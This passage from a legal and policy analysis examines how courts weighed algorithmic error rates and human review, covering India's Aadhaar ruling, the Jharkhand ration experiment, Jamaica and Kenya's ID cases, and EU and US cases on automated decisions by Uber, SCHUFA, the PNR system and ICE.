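Unlike the Wisconsin court, which had no local figure for how often COMPAS was wrong, India's Supreme Court had a very low national figure for Aadhaar, the government's biometric identity system. In 2018 the majority relied on that figure when it rejected the argument that Aadhaar cut poor people off from food and other benefits, though the figure probably measured something else.

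### What Aadhaar does

Aadhaar is a twelve-digit number that the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) issues to residents. UIDAI issued the first number in September 2010 and had enrolled about 1.1 billion people by 2018. Each person gave a name, date of birth, gender and address, and normally a photograph, ten fingerprints and scans of both irises.

The software then performs two different tasks:

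- De-duplication takes place at enrolment. The system compares the new person's biometrics with those of everyone already enrolled, so that nobody gets two numbers.
- Authentication takes place whenever people have to prove who they are. At a ration shop, a customer gives the number and puts a finger on a reader. UIDAI's central database compares the print with the one stored under that number and answers yes or no.

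Section 7 of the Aadhaar Act 2016 allows the government to require people to authenticate their identity, or prove they have an Aadhaar number, when they claim a subsidy, benefit or service that it pays for from its main fund. According to Privacy International's *Initial analysis of Indian Supreme Court decision on Aadhaar*, this covers much of the benefits system, including food rations and fuel subsidies for the poor.

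### The 2017 and 2018 rulings

K.S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge, challenged Aadhaar in 2012, when the scheme had no statutory basis. The Supreme Court of India issued two rulings that bear his name. The first, in August 2017, recognised the right to privacy but left Aadhaar to a smaller bench. In the second, *Justice K. S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) & Anr. v. Union of India* (2018), decided on 26 September 2018, five judges upheld most of the Aadhaar Act by four to one. Justice Sikri wrote for himself and two others, Justice Bhushan agreed in a separate opinion, and Justice Chandrachud dissented.

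The majority required changes to the government's scheme. Sikri cut the time UIDAI could keep authentication records from over five years to six months. He struck down the clause that let private companies use Aadhaar by contract, along with the rules linking it to bank accounts and mobile phones. He also required a more senior official, preferably sitting with a judge, to approve disclosures for national security. For the rest of the privacy challenge, he relied on the Act's data protections, under which UIDAI collects little information, may not record why a person is authenticating, and must keep its data separate from other databases.

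A judge can test most of these points by reading the rules. Deciding whether poor people were losing their rations required evidence of what happened in ration shops, and on this question the majority gave the government far more latitude.

### The majority's answer on exclusion

The petitioners argued that biometric matching is probabilistic, so it sometimes rejects the right person. Fingerprints change with age or injury, and a genuine claimant whose print fails may go without food. UIDAI claimed an accuracy of 99.76%. The petitioners calculated that the remaining 0.232% (the figures do not quite add up to 100) meant about 2.76 million people.

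Sikri gave four main answers:

- People who failed could prove their identity in other ways. The Attorney General cited a UIDAI circular of October 2017, and Sikri wrote that this "takes care of the problem".
- The government would fix the faults. Sikri called the scheme a "work in progress" and expressed a "genuine hope" that better technology would deal with them.
- Nobody had tested the evidence of harm. The petitioners cited field research by individuals and NGOs, the government disputed it, and Sikri thought it a poor basis for striking down an Act of Parliament.
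- Ending Aadhaar would do more harm. He wrote that 99.76% of beneficiaries would suffer, since the country would return to a system full of leakage and corruption.

The majority refused to let the project be "crucified on the unproven plea of exclusion of some". It recorded the Attorney General's statement that no deserving person would lose a benefit because authentication failed, and added that a provision for other means of identification in the regulations "would be appropriate". It set no deadline and did not ask the government to report how many people had failed authentication or what happened to them.

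The fourth answer overstates the harm of ending Aadhaar. People received rations with paper cards before Aadhaar existed, so scrapping it would not have excluded 99.76% of them. It would have brought back whatever theft Aadhaar had stopped, and the court had no reliable estimate of how much that was.

The first answer overstates the safeguard in the Act. Section 7 provides "alternate and viable means of identification" for people who have no Aadhaar number, but does not mention people who have a number but whose fingerprint fails. Their protection came from government circulars and a regulation telling agencies to set up their own procedures for exceptions. This safeguard existed, but UIDAI could not show that it operated. The petitioners asked whether anyone made surprise checks or field studies of the registers in which shops recorded exceptions. UIDAI replied that monitoring was up to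 the agencies and ministries concerned.

### Where 0.232% came from

Sikri attributed the accuracy figure only to UIDAI. Its likely origin is a set of enrolment statistics from 2012. In a press release on its enrolment system, UIDAI (2012) reported that 0.14% of people could not enrol biometrically and that the system missed 0.035% of duplicates. Slides by Nadhamuni, UIDAI's head of technology, give the same figure for missed duplicates and add that the system wrongly matched 0.057% of new applicants to someone already enrolled. Together they make

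0.14% + 0.057% + 0.035% = 0.232%.

This derivation is inferred from the arithmetic, but the match is exact. If it is right, we can infer very little about ration shops from the number. The three rates are shares of different groups, since one is a share of all applicants and another a share of people applying twice, so their sum is not an error rate. A missed duplicate also lets in an ineligible person without excluding anyone. The rate of false matches depends on the size of the database, which held 84 million people when UIDAI measured the rate and about 1.2 billion by 2018. Staff also reviewed these matches by hand, about 570 cases per million enrolments according to Deccan Herald's *Enrolment failure rate minimal*.

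Above all, these are errors in enrolment. Sikri treated their sum as the rate of "failure in authentication".

UIDAI had authentication figures and gave some of them to the court. The Quint (2018) and Biometric Update's *Aadhaar authentication rate falls to 88 percent* reported others that UIDAI's chief executive, Ajay Bhushan Pandey, presented in court. UIDAI also published a written answer to parliament in which the government gave annual figures.

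| Figure | What it measured |
|---|---|
| 0.232% | Probably three kinds of enrolment error added together |
| 1.87% | People in a 2012 rural pilot whom fingerprints could not authenticate |
| 5.0% to 9.1% | Biometric authentications that did not match, by year, 2013 to March 2018 |
| 6.00% | Aadhaar numbers that failed fingerprint authentication (37 million of 616 million) |
| 8.54% | Aadhaar numbers that failed iris authentication (0.9 million of 10.9 million) |
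| 12% | Failure rate for government services, as presented in court |

The 6% and 8.54% figures appear in Sikri's own opinion, about 220 pages before he relies on 0.232%. The 6% fingerprint figure is about 26 times as high as 0.232%.

None of these figures is a rate of wrongful refusal either. A match can fail because an impostor tried it, or because somebody typed the wrong number or placed a finger badly. UIDAI stressed that a failure need not mean losing a benefit, because agencies had to provide an alternative. But Pandey told the court that UIDAI counts an authentication as successful even when several attempts failed earlier the same day, so an elderly customer who needs five tries may be counted as a success.

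Nobody tested the 0.232% figure. The petitioners had used it themselves to show how many people it represented, so it was hard for them to dispute, and Sikri noted that both sides were using it. Their lawyers questioned Pandey, but the petitions had gone directly to the Supreme Court, so there had been no trial at which experts could give evidence and be cross-examined. In *A judgment without aadhaar*, a critique of both opinions, the computer scientist Banerjee (2018) complained that UIDAI never supplied results from a controlled experiment on its matching and that the court never asked for any.

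### The same failure rate, spread or concentrated

Even taken at face value, 0.232% understates the problem. Rations are monthly, so a household may have to authenticate twelve times a year. If each attempt fails independently with probability 0.232%, the share of households that fail at least once in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.00232)¹² ≈ 2.75%.

Of 100,000 households, about 2,750 fail authentication at least once, and only about 35 of those fail more than once. Most of the 2,750 can come back the next day or next month and collect their grain.

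However, failures are unlikely to be independent, because worn fingerprints are still worn the following month. If 232 of the 100,000 households failed every time and the rest never did, the monthly failure rate would still be 0.232%, with about 2,784 failures a year, but the same 232 households would account for all of them. Without an alternative, they would get no grain at all. Manual workers, elderly people living alone and people with leprosy or damaged hands are more likely than others to be in this group. UIDAI told the court that fingerprint failure was slightly more common among people over 70.

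A low average error rate can therefore mean either that many people are inconvenienced once or that a few are permanently excluded. Sikri recognised that age, accident and disability cause failures, and he insisted that nobody should lose a benefit for those reasons. But he weighed the 0.232% against the 99.76% as if only the size of the failure rate mattered.

### Chandrachud's dissent and the burden of proof

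In his dissent from the Supreme Court of India's judgment, Chandrachud called for judges to scrutinise "the structure and effect of the project". He held that no rate of failure is acceptable for basic entitlements such as food grain, because a family that loses its ration may go hungry. The Wire reported him saying in court, "Constitutional guarantees cannot be compromised by vicissitudes of technology". Scroll.in noted his objection that UIDAI both ran the scheme and judged complaints about it. He also thought the government could have met its aims in less intrusive ways.

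A standard of zero error is hard to defend because it would also rule out the old system, in which paper ration cards got lost and dealers cheated the people who held them. Banerjee thought Chandrachud went too far in objecting to probabilistic methods as such, since they are used throughout computing, including in secure internet connections. But unlike the majority, Banerjee distinguished de-duplication, which can tolerate some false matches, from authentication. He considered it unacceptable for authentication to reject the right person when the law gives that person an unconditional right to food, and he found it baffling that the majority had kept authentication.

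Chandrachud's argument is stronger as an argument about proof. Banerjee observed that the majority put the burden on the petitioners to show that Aadhaar was not the least intrusive means available, while Chandrachud put the burden on the government to show that it was. Neither side offered a worked-out alternative. The petitioners suggested smart cards but did not design a scheme around them. Bansal (2018), in *Aadhaar authentication failure in Supreme Court is a fake issue*, replied that most Indian smart-card schemes had also collected biometrics, in proprietary formats that vendors controlled.

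On exclusion, the missing evidence was simpler. The share of recipients who wrongly go without is

share whom authentication wrongly rejects × share of those whom the alternative fails to help.

Suppose that authentication wrongly rejects 6% of 100 million recipients. If shops serve 95% of those 6 million by other means, 300,000 people go without. If they serve half, 3 million do. To win on the majority's approach, the petitioners needed to measure both the share of recipients wrongly rejected and the share of those served by other means, across the whole country. Even UIDAI could not give failure rates by state, because it did not track where authentications took place. If the burden had been on the government, it would have had to ask its ministries to count the entries in the exception registers and compare the total with the number of failed authentications.

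UIDAI also sometimes treated missing evidence as favourable evidence. By March 2018 it had rejected 69 million applications as biometric duplicates. The petitioners asked how many of the rejected applicants were genuine. UIDAI replied that none of them had complained or gone to court, so the genuine ones must have enrolled successfully later. But people too poor to manage without rations are unlikely to go to court over a rejected application.

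Sikri was right that disputed field reports are a weak basis for striking down a statute, but the court could have had them tested. In 2002, in a long-running case on the right to food, it had appointed commissioners to monitor whether food schemes reached the people entitled to them. It could have asked similar investigators to visit a random sample of ration shops while leaving the Act in force.

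### What happened in Jharkhand

Researchers were already running such a test in Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) describes the experiment, which they ran with the state government as it brought biometric authentication into its ration shops from 2016. It covered 132 sub-districts with about 15 million beneficiaries. A random draw decided which sub-districts would get the new system first, and the rest served as a comparison group. The researchers surveyed households in both groups and compared what they received with what the government had sent out.

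Authentication on its own did not reduce leakage, the gap between the grain the state issues and the grain that reaches households. A fingerprint reader can stop a dealer from claiming grain for someone who does not exist or is not there, but not from handing a real customer four kilos and recording five. The average household received no less grain but had slightly more trouble collecting it. Households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card before the change received about 10% less grain.

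In 2017 the state also used the authentication data to decide how much new grain to send each shop, deducting any stock that the records showed the dealer should still have. Leakage then fell substantially, but so did the amount households received, since many dealers no longer had the grain and passed the shortfall on to their customers. Over the course of the reforms, between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point. The researchers blamed this mainly on how the state managed the transition.

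Sikri held that Aadhaar had a rational connection to reducing leakage. The experiment does not support this for authentication alone. It gives some support for authentication combined with stock control, although the researchers could not randomise the stock control and had to infer its effect from the timing. The harm to legitimate beneficiaries was large. Fingerprint errors explain little of it. A deduction rule and missing links between databases caused most of it, and even an accurate rate of authentication failure would not have captured that harm.

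The court could not have read these results, which the researchers first published in 2020, but other evidence of the same kind of harm was available. Global Voices' *Despite proven flaws, India's biometric ID scheme was upheld* (2018) described the 2017 death of Santoshi, an eleven-year-old girl in Jharkhand whose family had lost its rations because its card was not linked to Aadhaar. Campaigners said she starved, while state officials blamed illness. The finance ministry's Economic Survey for 2016–17 had cited estimates of authentication failure as high as 49% in Jharkhand.

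### Audits and field evidence

Linking fails easily when the underlying records are wrong. A survey in three states, summarised by its researchers in the BBC's *World's biggest ID scheme Aadhaar still poses risks*, found errors in the basic details of 8.8% of the people enrolled. *Aadhaar Failures* describes Sanni Tuti, whose misspelt name stopped the databases from matching, and Dukhni Devi, who had waited thirteen months after handing in her paperwork. Although procedures for exceptions existed on paper, it was unclear how people who had enrolled without biometrics, because they could not give any, were supposed to authenticate afterwards.

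The most authoritative check came from a 2022 performance audit of UIDAI by the Comptroller and Auditor General of India, the national auditor. The auditors listed the court's requirement that no deserving person be denied a benefit after a failed authentication. They found that UIDAI had no system for analysing why authentications failed, more than three years after the court had been reassured by officials' promptness in fixing problems. They traced some authentication problems to poor biometrics at enrolment. More than 73% of the 30.4 million biometric updates in 2018–19 were made by people paying to correct faulty biometrics.

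### India after 2018

Parliament amended the Aadhaar Act in 2019 to let people enrolled as children cancel their number on turning eighteen, and to let individuals bring criminal complaints, as the court had suggested. The amendment also let banks and phone companies use Aadhaar with the customer's consent, which restored part of what the court had struck down. In January 2021 the court refused by four to one to review its judgment. Chandrachud dissented again, this time because a larger bench had yet to consider whether Parliament could validly have passed the Act as a money bill, which the upper house cannot veto.

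The question of exclusion returned to the court within weeks. Santoshi's mother, Koili Devi, claimed that the government had cancelled some 30 million ration cards because they were not linked to Aadhaar. The judges called the matter serious and ordered the government to respond. Some years later, a member of parliament was still asking the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology whether anyone had surveyed how many genuine beneficiaries were denied benefits when biometric verification failed.

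In *Pragya Prasun v. Union of India* (April 2025), two Supreme Court judges took a more practical approach. Acid-attack survivors and blind people could not open bank accounts because the online identity check required them to blink at a camera. The judges issued twenty directions, including alternatives to blinking, regular accessibility audits and human review of rejected applications. Compliance with these orders can be checked. But they apply to digital identity checks by banks and other services, and do not require anyone to measure exclusion from rations.

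The data protections that the majority relied on have also changed slowly. India had no general data protection statute in 2018, and Parliament passed one only in 2023. In November 2025 the government issued the rules to put it into effect, giving organisations eighteen months to meet most of the duties.

### Jamaica and Kenya

Other courts drew on the Indian opinions. Jamaica's National Identification and Registration Act of 2017 would have required every resident to register, give biometric data and hold a card for dealing with the government. According to Biometric Update's *Jamaica’s Constitutional Court strikes down national biometric system*, the authorities had not yet decided which biometrics to use. Julian Robinson, an opposition politician, sued before the system started.

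The Supreme Court of Jamaica (2019) began its summary of the case by asking who bears the burden of proof and whether judges should presume a statute constitutional. Jamaica's Charter allows limits on rights only if they are "demonstrably justified in a free and democratic society". Following the Canadian *Oakes* test, the three judges read this as requiring the state to justify any limit, and found that it had not done so. Chief Justice Sykes preferred Chandrachud's reasoning to Sikri's. All three struck down the main provisions, and *NIDS struck down!* (Jamaicans for Justice, 2019) reported that the whole Act fell because the rest could not stand alone. Parliament passed a voluntary scheme in 2021.

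The two rulings differ partly because the Jamaican scheme was more compulsory. The Jamaican Act required everybody to register, with criminal penalties, whereas Indians needed Aadhaar only to claim benefits or file taxes. But the Jamaican system also had no operating record, which would normally favour deference. The burden of proof mattered more. The Jamaican government lost because it could not justify a system that had not yet harmed anybody, while the Indian government won even though people were already reporting harm.

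Kenya's High Court took a position between the two. In 2019 the Kenyan government had begun collecting biometric data for a national database, and it planned to give each person a *Huduma Namba*, or service number. The Nubian Rights Forum, which represents a minority that has long struggled to get identity documents, argued that the system would exclude its members. In January 2020 three judges struck out the collection of DNA and GPS coordinates. They accepted that some people might be excluded but, like Sikri, did not think this enough to make the system unconstitutional. However, they barred the government from going ahead until it had a comprehensive regulatory framework, including rules for people without documents or with poor biometrics.

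The Kenyan government issued regulations and started distributing cards that November. In October 2021 Justice Ngaah stopped the rollout because officials had not carried out the data protection impact assessment that a 2019 statute required, and he ordered them to do one first. The order required only that an assessment exist, so a poor one might have satisfied it. It was still easier to enforce than the Indian Attorney General's assurance, because a judge can tell whether an assessment exists, while nobody in India was counting the people the assurance was supposed to protect.

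## Human review of automated outputs

In *Pragya Prasun*, Indian judges ordered human review of rejected applications. Defendants often offer this safeguard without being ordered to. The Wisconsin court relied on the sentencing judge's freedom to disagree with COMPAS, and the police in *Bridges* relied on a "human failsafe", an officer who checked each face match before anyone acted on it. A reviewer may correct the software's mistakes or approve them, and can also add new ones.

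### Meaningful and nominal review

Review is meaningful when the reviewer is able to change the outcome and does so when the facts call for it. It is nominal when someone signs off whatever the software produces. Four things help to tell them apart:

- Authority: the reviewer may overrule the output without risking punishment or needing a permission that nobody gives.
- Information: the reviewer can see what the output rests on, and ideally knows something the software does not, such as the affected person's own account.
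- Time: an official with 200 flags to clear in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each.
- Actual overruling: the reviewer sometimes departs from the output, roughly as often as the output is wrong.

How often reviewers overrule software does not prove whether they are reviewing carefully or deciding correctly. If the software is right 99 times in 100, a perfect reviewer overrules it only once in 100, and a reviewer who overrules it often may be wrong.

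A reviewer with authority, information and time may still approve everything because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than it deserves. The EU's AI Act, which names this tendency, may be the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, according to Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). The Act requires companies that build high-risk systems to enable human overseers to remain aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that this will achieve much. The duty falls on the company that builds the system, but the bias also depends on how the organisation that uses it arranges the work. It would also be hard to prove that a reviewer relied too much on the software, because often nobody knows what the right answer was.

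European law also gives companies a reason to involve a person. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, statutes and explicit consent, all of which require safeguards. The article does not apply if a company shows that a human really took part in the decision. In the Dutch case note *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Metikoš (2023) explains that, under the European data protection authorities' guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, so symbolic involvement does not count.

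### Airline passengers and a tool that is usually wrong

The EU's 2016 PNR Directive requires airlines to send booking data, known as passenger name records, to a special unit in each member state. Software compares the data with police databases and preset criteria to identify people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. An official must check each match before the unit passes it on.

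In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a Belgian human rights group's challenge to the directive. Unlike the justices in *Loomis*, the judges had figures on the accuracy of the system at issue. According to a European Commission working document, human reviewers found that at least five of every six people the software identified in 2018 and 2019 were wrong matches.

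The Court held that so many false positives limited the system's suitability but did not destroy it, since the software had also found some passengers who did pose a risk. Suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning" of the human check. The Court upheld the directive, but only on a strict reading of what that check involves:

- Each unit must give its reviewers clear and objective criteria for deciding whether a match is genuine and whether the software is discriminating.
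- The unit must not pass on a match that gives no grounds for reasonable suspicion.
- It must document the processing, including the human review, so that others can verify that it was lawful.
- Where the reviewer and the software disagree, the police and other authorities must prefer the reviewer.
- A person who suffers an adverse decision must be able to understand how the criteria work, and a court hearing the case must be able to examine them.

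The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human intervention. It reasoned that officials might be unable to find out why such a system had produced a match, which could make the individual review redundant. Access to that information therefore becomes a legal condition of review. The argument is strongest for detecting discrimination. It is weaker for clearing individuals, because a reviewer can often do that from the person's own records without understanding the system.

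The five-in-six figure is good evidence that reviewers overrule the software, but weak evidence that they do so correctly, because the reviewers' own verdict decided which matches counted as wrong. A unit that cleared five in every six people at random would have produced the same figure while letting most of the genuine suspects go. Checking whether the reviewers were right would require following up both the people they cleared and the people they referred onward.

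EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, called the outcome regrettable in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022). A comment on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) objected that the Court never clarified how many false positives would be too many. Without a limit, a government can respond to almost any error rate by promising more review, while officials go through the travel records of hundreds of innocent people to clear them.

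### Uber's risk team

The PNR case tested the rules themselves. The Amsterdam courts had to decide what one company's reviewers had done in four cases.

Uber closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and told them that the decision was final. The drivers argued that software had made the decision, but Uber replied that the software only raised a signal. According to WageIndicator's *UBER BV / Uber drivers (deactivation of drivers' accounts)*, Uber explained that it closes an account only after two employees in its risk team agree. The district court accepted this in March 2021 because the drivers had not contested it, and Dutch civil procedure treats an uncontested statement as proven (EU Law Analysis, 2021).

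On appeal in April 2023, the result changed for three of the four drivers. Uber's protocol required employees to look at facts beyond the software's signal to confirm or rule out fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not explained how the employees had influenced these decisions. The judges also saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers* adds that the court had no examples or numbers of cases in which the team spoke to a driver after a temporary block and based its decision on the conversation. The judges concluded that the review was not much more than "a purely symbolic act". The translation is by Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, whose author had advised the drivers' lawyer.

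The remaining driver lost because it was undisputed that Uber had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and the court thought that made real human involvement plausible enough. An interview is reasonable evidence that software did not decide alone, but much weaker evidence that the review worked, since an interviewer can listen and then confirm what the software found. Article 22 did not require the judges to ask whether any of the four drivers had committed fraud.

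The driver who got an interview also lost the right to an explanation of the software, because the Dutch court limited that right to fully automated decisions. Under this reading, a company that adds a real reviewer no longer has to explain its software. Metikoš criticises the limit because people also need an explanation when a human decides but an algorithm plays a crucial part. The Austrian data protection authority had read the GDPR more broadly in 2020.

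Where the right applied, the court rejected Uber's argument that trade secrecy justified refusing all information. Eurofound's *Amsterdam court of appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that a court later ruled that Uber had failed to comply and imposed a penalty of €584,000.

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, its French counterpart. The fine covered temporary blocks on drivers for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent blocks for low customer ratings. The regulator found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. Uber said it would appeal and that its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. A policy shows that the safeguard exists, but the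 regulator found that nobody had carried it out.

### SCHUFA and the score that decides

Companies can also split the work, so that one calculates the score and another employs the human who decides. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held and how it had calculated her score. It described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and added that its customers made the actual decisions.

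The Court held that the score was itself an automated decision. The German court had found that a bank refuses a loan "in almost all cases" if the applicant's score is too low, so the score played a "determining role". Treating it as mere preparation would have left a gap in the law. The agency would owe no explanation because it had not decided, and the bank could give none because it generally does not know how the score works. Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless one of Article 22's exceptions applies, with suitable safeguards. Where national law permits such scoring, the safeguards include measures to minimise errors, the right to human intervention and the right to contest the decision.

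A December 2023 comment on Verfassungsblog noted that the ruling rests on a finding of fact. A bank whose staff often lend to people with low scores might fall outside it, and the bank's lending files would show how often this happens. Checking this is a more useful test than the Wisconsin distinction between "considering" a score and "relying" on it, which depends on the words a judge uses. The test might also have helped the interviewed Uber driver, if Uber nearly always closes accounts that its software flags for fraud.

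The rate at which banks refuse applicants with low scores is an incomplete test of human review. Banks might refuse almost all of these applicants because staff follow the score without thinking, or because the score is very good at identifying people who will not repay. The Court did not need to decide which, because Article 22 protects people from the risks of automated decisions whether or not a given decision is correct.

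### Release figures in New York

In *Velesaca*, the claimants used outcome figures to argue that no individual review was taking place. For many of the people it arrests for deportation, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) can choose detention, release or bond while their cases continue. From 2013 its officers used a risk assessment tool that could recommend any of these or refer the case to a supervisor. According to the complaint, ICE removed the tool's bond recommendation in 2015 and its release recommendation in 2017. After that, an officer could free someone only by departing from the tool's recommendation or deciding a case it had referred to a supervisor.

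The claimants said that ICE's New York office had adopted a secret policy of releasing almost nobody, which ICE denied. William Joyce, a deputy director of the office, stated that staff had refused release in most cases "after an individualized custody review". He pointed out that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in fiscal year 2019 involved people with a criminal conviction or pending charges.

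In *Velesaca v. Decker* (2020), Judge Hellerstein had an analysis of ICE's own data before him. David Hausman, a doctoral candidate at Stanford, had compared decisions before and after 6 June 2017.

| | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All cases: released | 2,227 of 13,532 (16%) | 109 of 6,788 (under 2%) |
| All cases: bond set | 1,719 of 13,532 (13%) | 4 of 6,901 (under 0.1%) |
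| Low-risk cases: released | 348 of 874 (40%) | 9 of 322 (3%) |
| Low-risk cases: bond set | 61 of 874 (7%) | 3 of 322 (1%) |
| Low-risk cases: detained without bond | 465 of 874 (53%) | 310 of 322 (96%) |

The low-risk cases are the most telling. ICE's own tool rated these people as unlikely to flee or be dangerous, so criminal records across the whole caseload do not easily explain why nearly all of them stayed in detention. The group is small, and officers may have information that the tool lacks. Even so, it's hard to see how hundreds of separate judgments could have raised the detention rate from 53% to 96% at about the time the agency changed its software.

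Judge Hellerstein granted a preliminary injunction ordering ICE to set aside the no-release policy and return to individual decisions, according to UCLA COVID Behind Bars' *Velesaca v. Decker*. Release rates can show that individual review is not happening, but not whether it is done well, because an office that released 40% of low-risk people might still be releasing the wrong ones.

The order was hard to enforce. In a motion that December, the claimants' lawyers at the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020) said an ICE witness had testified that the agency had not identified or changed any substantive custody policy in response. They said it had created a form and was still using the altered tool. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention*, an academic study of ICE data, concluded that officers had manipulated the tool and subjected low-risk immigrants to blanket detention. Immigration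 Policy Tracking Project's *ICE's 'No Release Policy' Is Back In Effect* (2025) reports the lawyers' later claim that the office released one person and offered bond to none between January 2024 and February 2025.

### When review makes things worse

Proof that reviewers are active does not establish that they reduce errors. Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions and gets 500 of them wrong. Reviewers check them all, correcting 30% of the wrong decisions (150) and mistakenly reversing 2% of the right ones (190). The number of errors rises from 500 to 540.

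- Wrong decisions corrected: 30% × 500 = 150
- Right decisions reversed: 2% × 9,500 = 190
- Wrong decisions at the end: 500 − 150 + 190 = 540

These reviewers overruled the software 340 times and could produce a log of it, so they would probably have satisfied the Amsterdam judges. Yet their review left 40 more people with a wrong decision than the software alone would have.

Let *e* be the share of decisions that are wrong before review, *c* the share of those that reviewers correct, and *r* the share of right decisions that they reverse. Review reduces errors only if

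c × e > r × (1 − e).

| Wrong before review | Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions reversed | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30% | 2% | 540 |
| 500 | 40% | 2% | 490 |
| 500 | 30% | 1% | 445 |
| 2,000 | 30% | 2% | 1,560 |
| 100 | 30% | 2% | 268 |

If reviewers correct 30% of the software's errors and spoil 2% of its correct outputs, review helps only when the software is wrong more than 6.25% of the time. An agency that upgrades its software can therefore turn a useful review process into a harmful one, even if the process itself stays the same. The calculation also supports the Court of Justice's position on passenger data. When 500 of every 600 matches are wrong, even these mediocre reviewers would correct 150 and spoil only 2.

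Under this formula, review lowers the number of errors if more than half of the reversals are right, and here only 150 of 340 were. A court can therefore learn the net effect by having someone independent decide the 340 reversed cases again, or a random sample of them, instead of all 10,000. This will not reveal the 350 errors that reviewers missed. An agency could measure those by planting cases with known answers in the reviewers' queue and counting how many they catch.

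Comparing error totals also means treating all errors as equally bad. Suppose the 500 are all wrongful refusals of a benefit, and the 190 are all payments to people who do not qualify. A government that considers a wrongful refusal at least 1.3 times as harmful as a wrongful payment should keep the reviewers. A court may reasonably leave that weighting to the government, but the government can apply it only after somebody has counted both kinds of error.

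### Experiments and field studies

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* reviewed 41 policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require human discretion, and others require meaningful human input. Green concluded from research on how people use algorithms that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Green wanted agencies to produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they adopt the algorithm.

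In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied American bail judges who could depart from an algorithm's recommendation. Because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, they relied on the near-random assignment of cases to judges. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than chance. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. A court that knows only that judges can depart from the recommendation therefore can't tell whether a particular judge's overrides are likely to improve on it.

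The Dane County trial suggests a more favourable view of judges. A pretrial risk score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions there. In a later analysis, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score did not measurably improve the accuracy of decisions about cash bail, and that the score alone would have been less accurate than the judge.

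Reviewers seem to do best when they have information that the software lacks. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child-abuse hotline where a technical fault had caused the risk tool to display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with the call itself and the family's records. This gives practical support to the Amsterdam court's interest in whether Uber had spoken to the drivers, because a conversation can provide facts outside the software's data.

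Discrimination is harder to detect this way, since a biased recommendation may look sensible in any one file. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system that either discriminated or was designed to be fair. The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the system. These findings cast doubt on the PNR ruling's reliance on reviewers to exclude discriminatory results, although the Court also required written review criteria and outside monitoring.

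Automation bias does not fully explain why reviewers defer to automated outputs. In three Dutch experiments, the last with 1,345 civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no sign that people followed an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. Reviewers may defer to advice whoever gives it, in which case training them specifically about machines would not address the problem.

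Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on criminal justice from 2010 to 2025 and concluded that risk tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges often override the tools, and there is little evidence on when this helps. They stress that a judge may notice something relevant that the tool never records, such as remorse, but may also respond to fatigue or to a defendant's manner. A figure for *c* or *r* from one court or agency therefore can't safely be applied to another, and an agency that wants to rely on its reviewers has to test them itself.

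### Dignity and accountability

Defenders of human review can accept all of this and reply that reducing errors is only one of its purposes, so it would be worth having even if it left the error rate unchanged. They can argue that a person who loses a livelihood or goes to jail is owed the attention of someone who can understand what that means, and that a human decision-maker, unlike an automated score, can give reasons, answer for them and be cross-examined.

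The dignity argument for human review is serious, and a court could accept it without any figures on accuracy. But it also depends on facts. The organisation should show that the reviewer received the person's account, had the power to act on it, and gave reasons that respond to it. Uber could show at most part of this for one driver in four. Nominal review fails the dignity test more plainly than the accuracy test, because the organisation tells people that somebody considered their case when nobody did. Asking affected people whether they felt heard would be useful but not enough, since a kind interviewer with no power to change the decision might score well.

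If human review is meant to provide accountability, the evidence would be cases where somebody answered for a wrong decision, such as a manager who had to change a practice or an agency that paid compensation. Green suspects that oversight policies instead let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to front-line staff. Albright's finding about bail judges suggests that judges can also shift blame to the algorithm. If each side can blame the other, adding a reviewer may leave nobody accountable.

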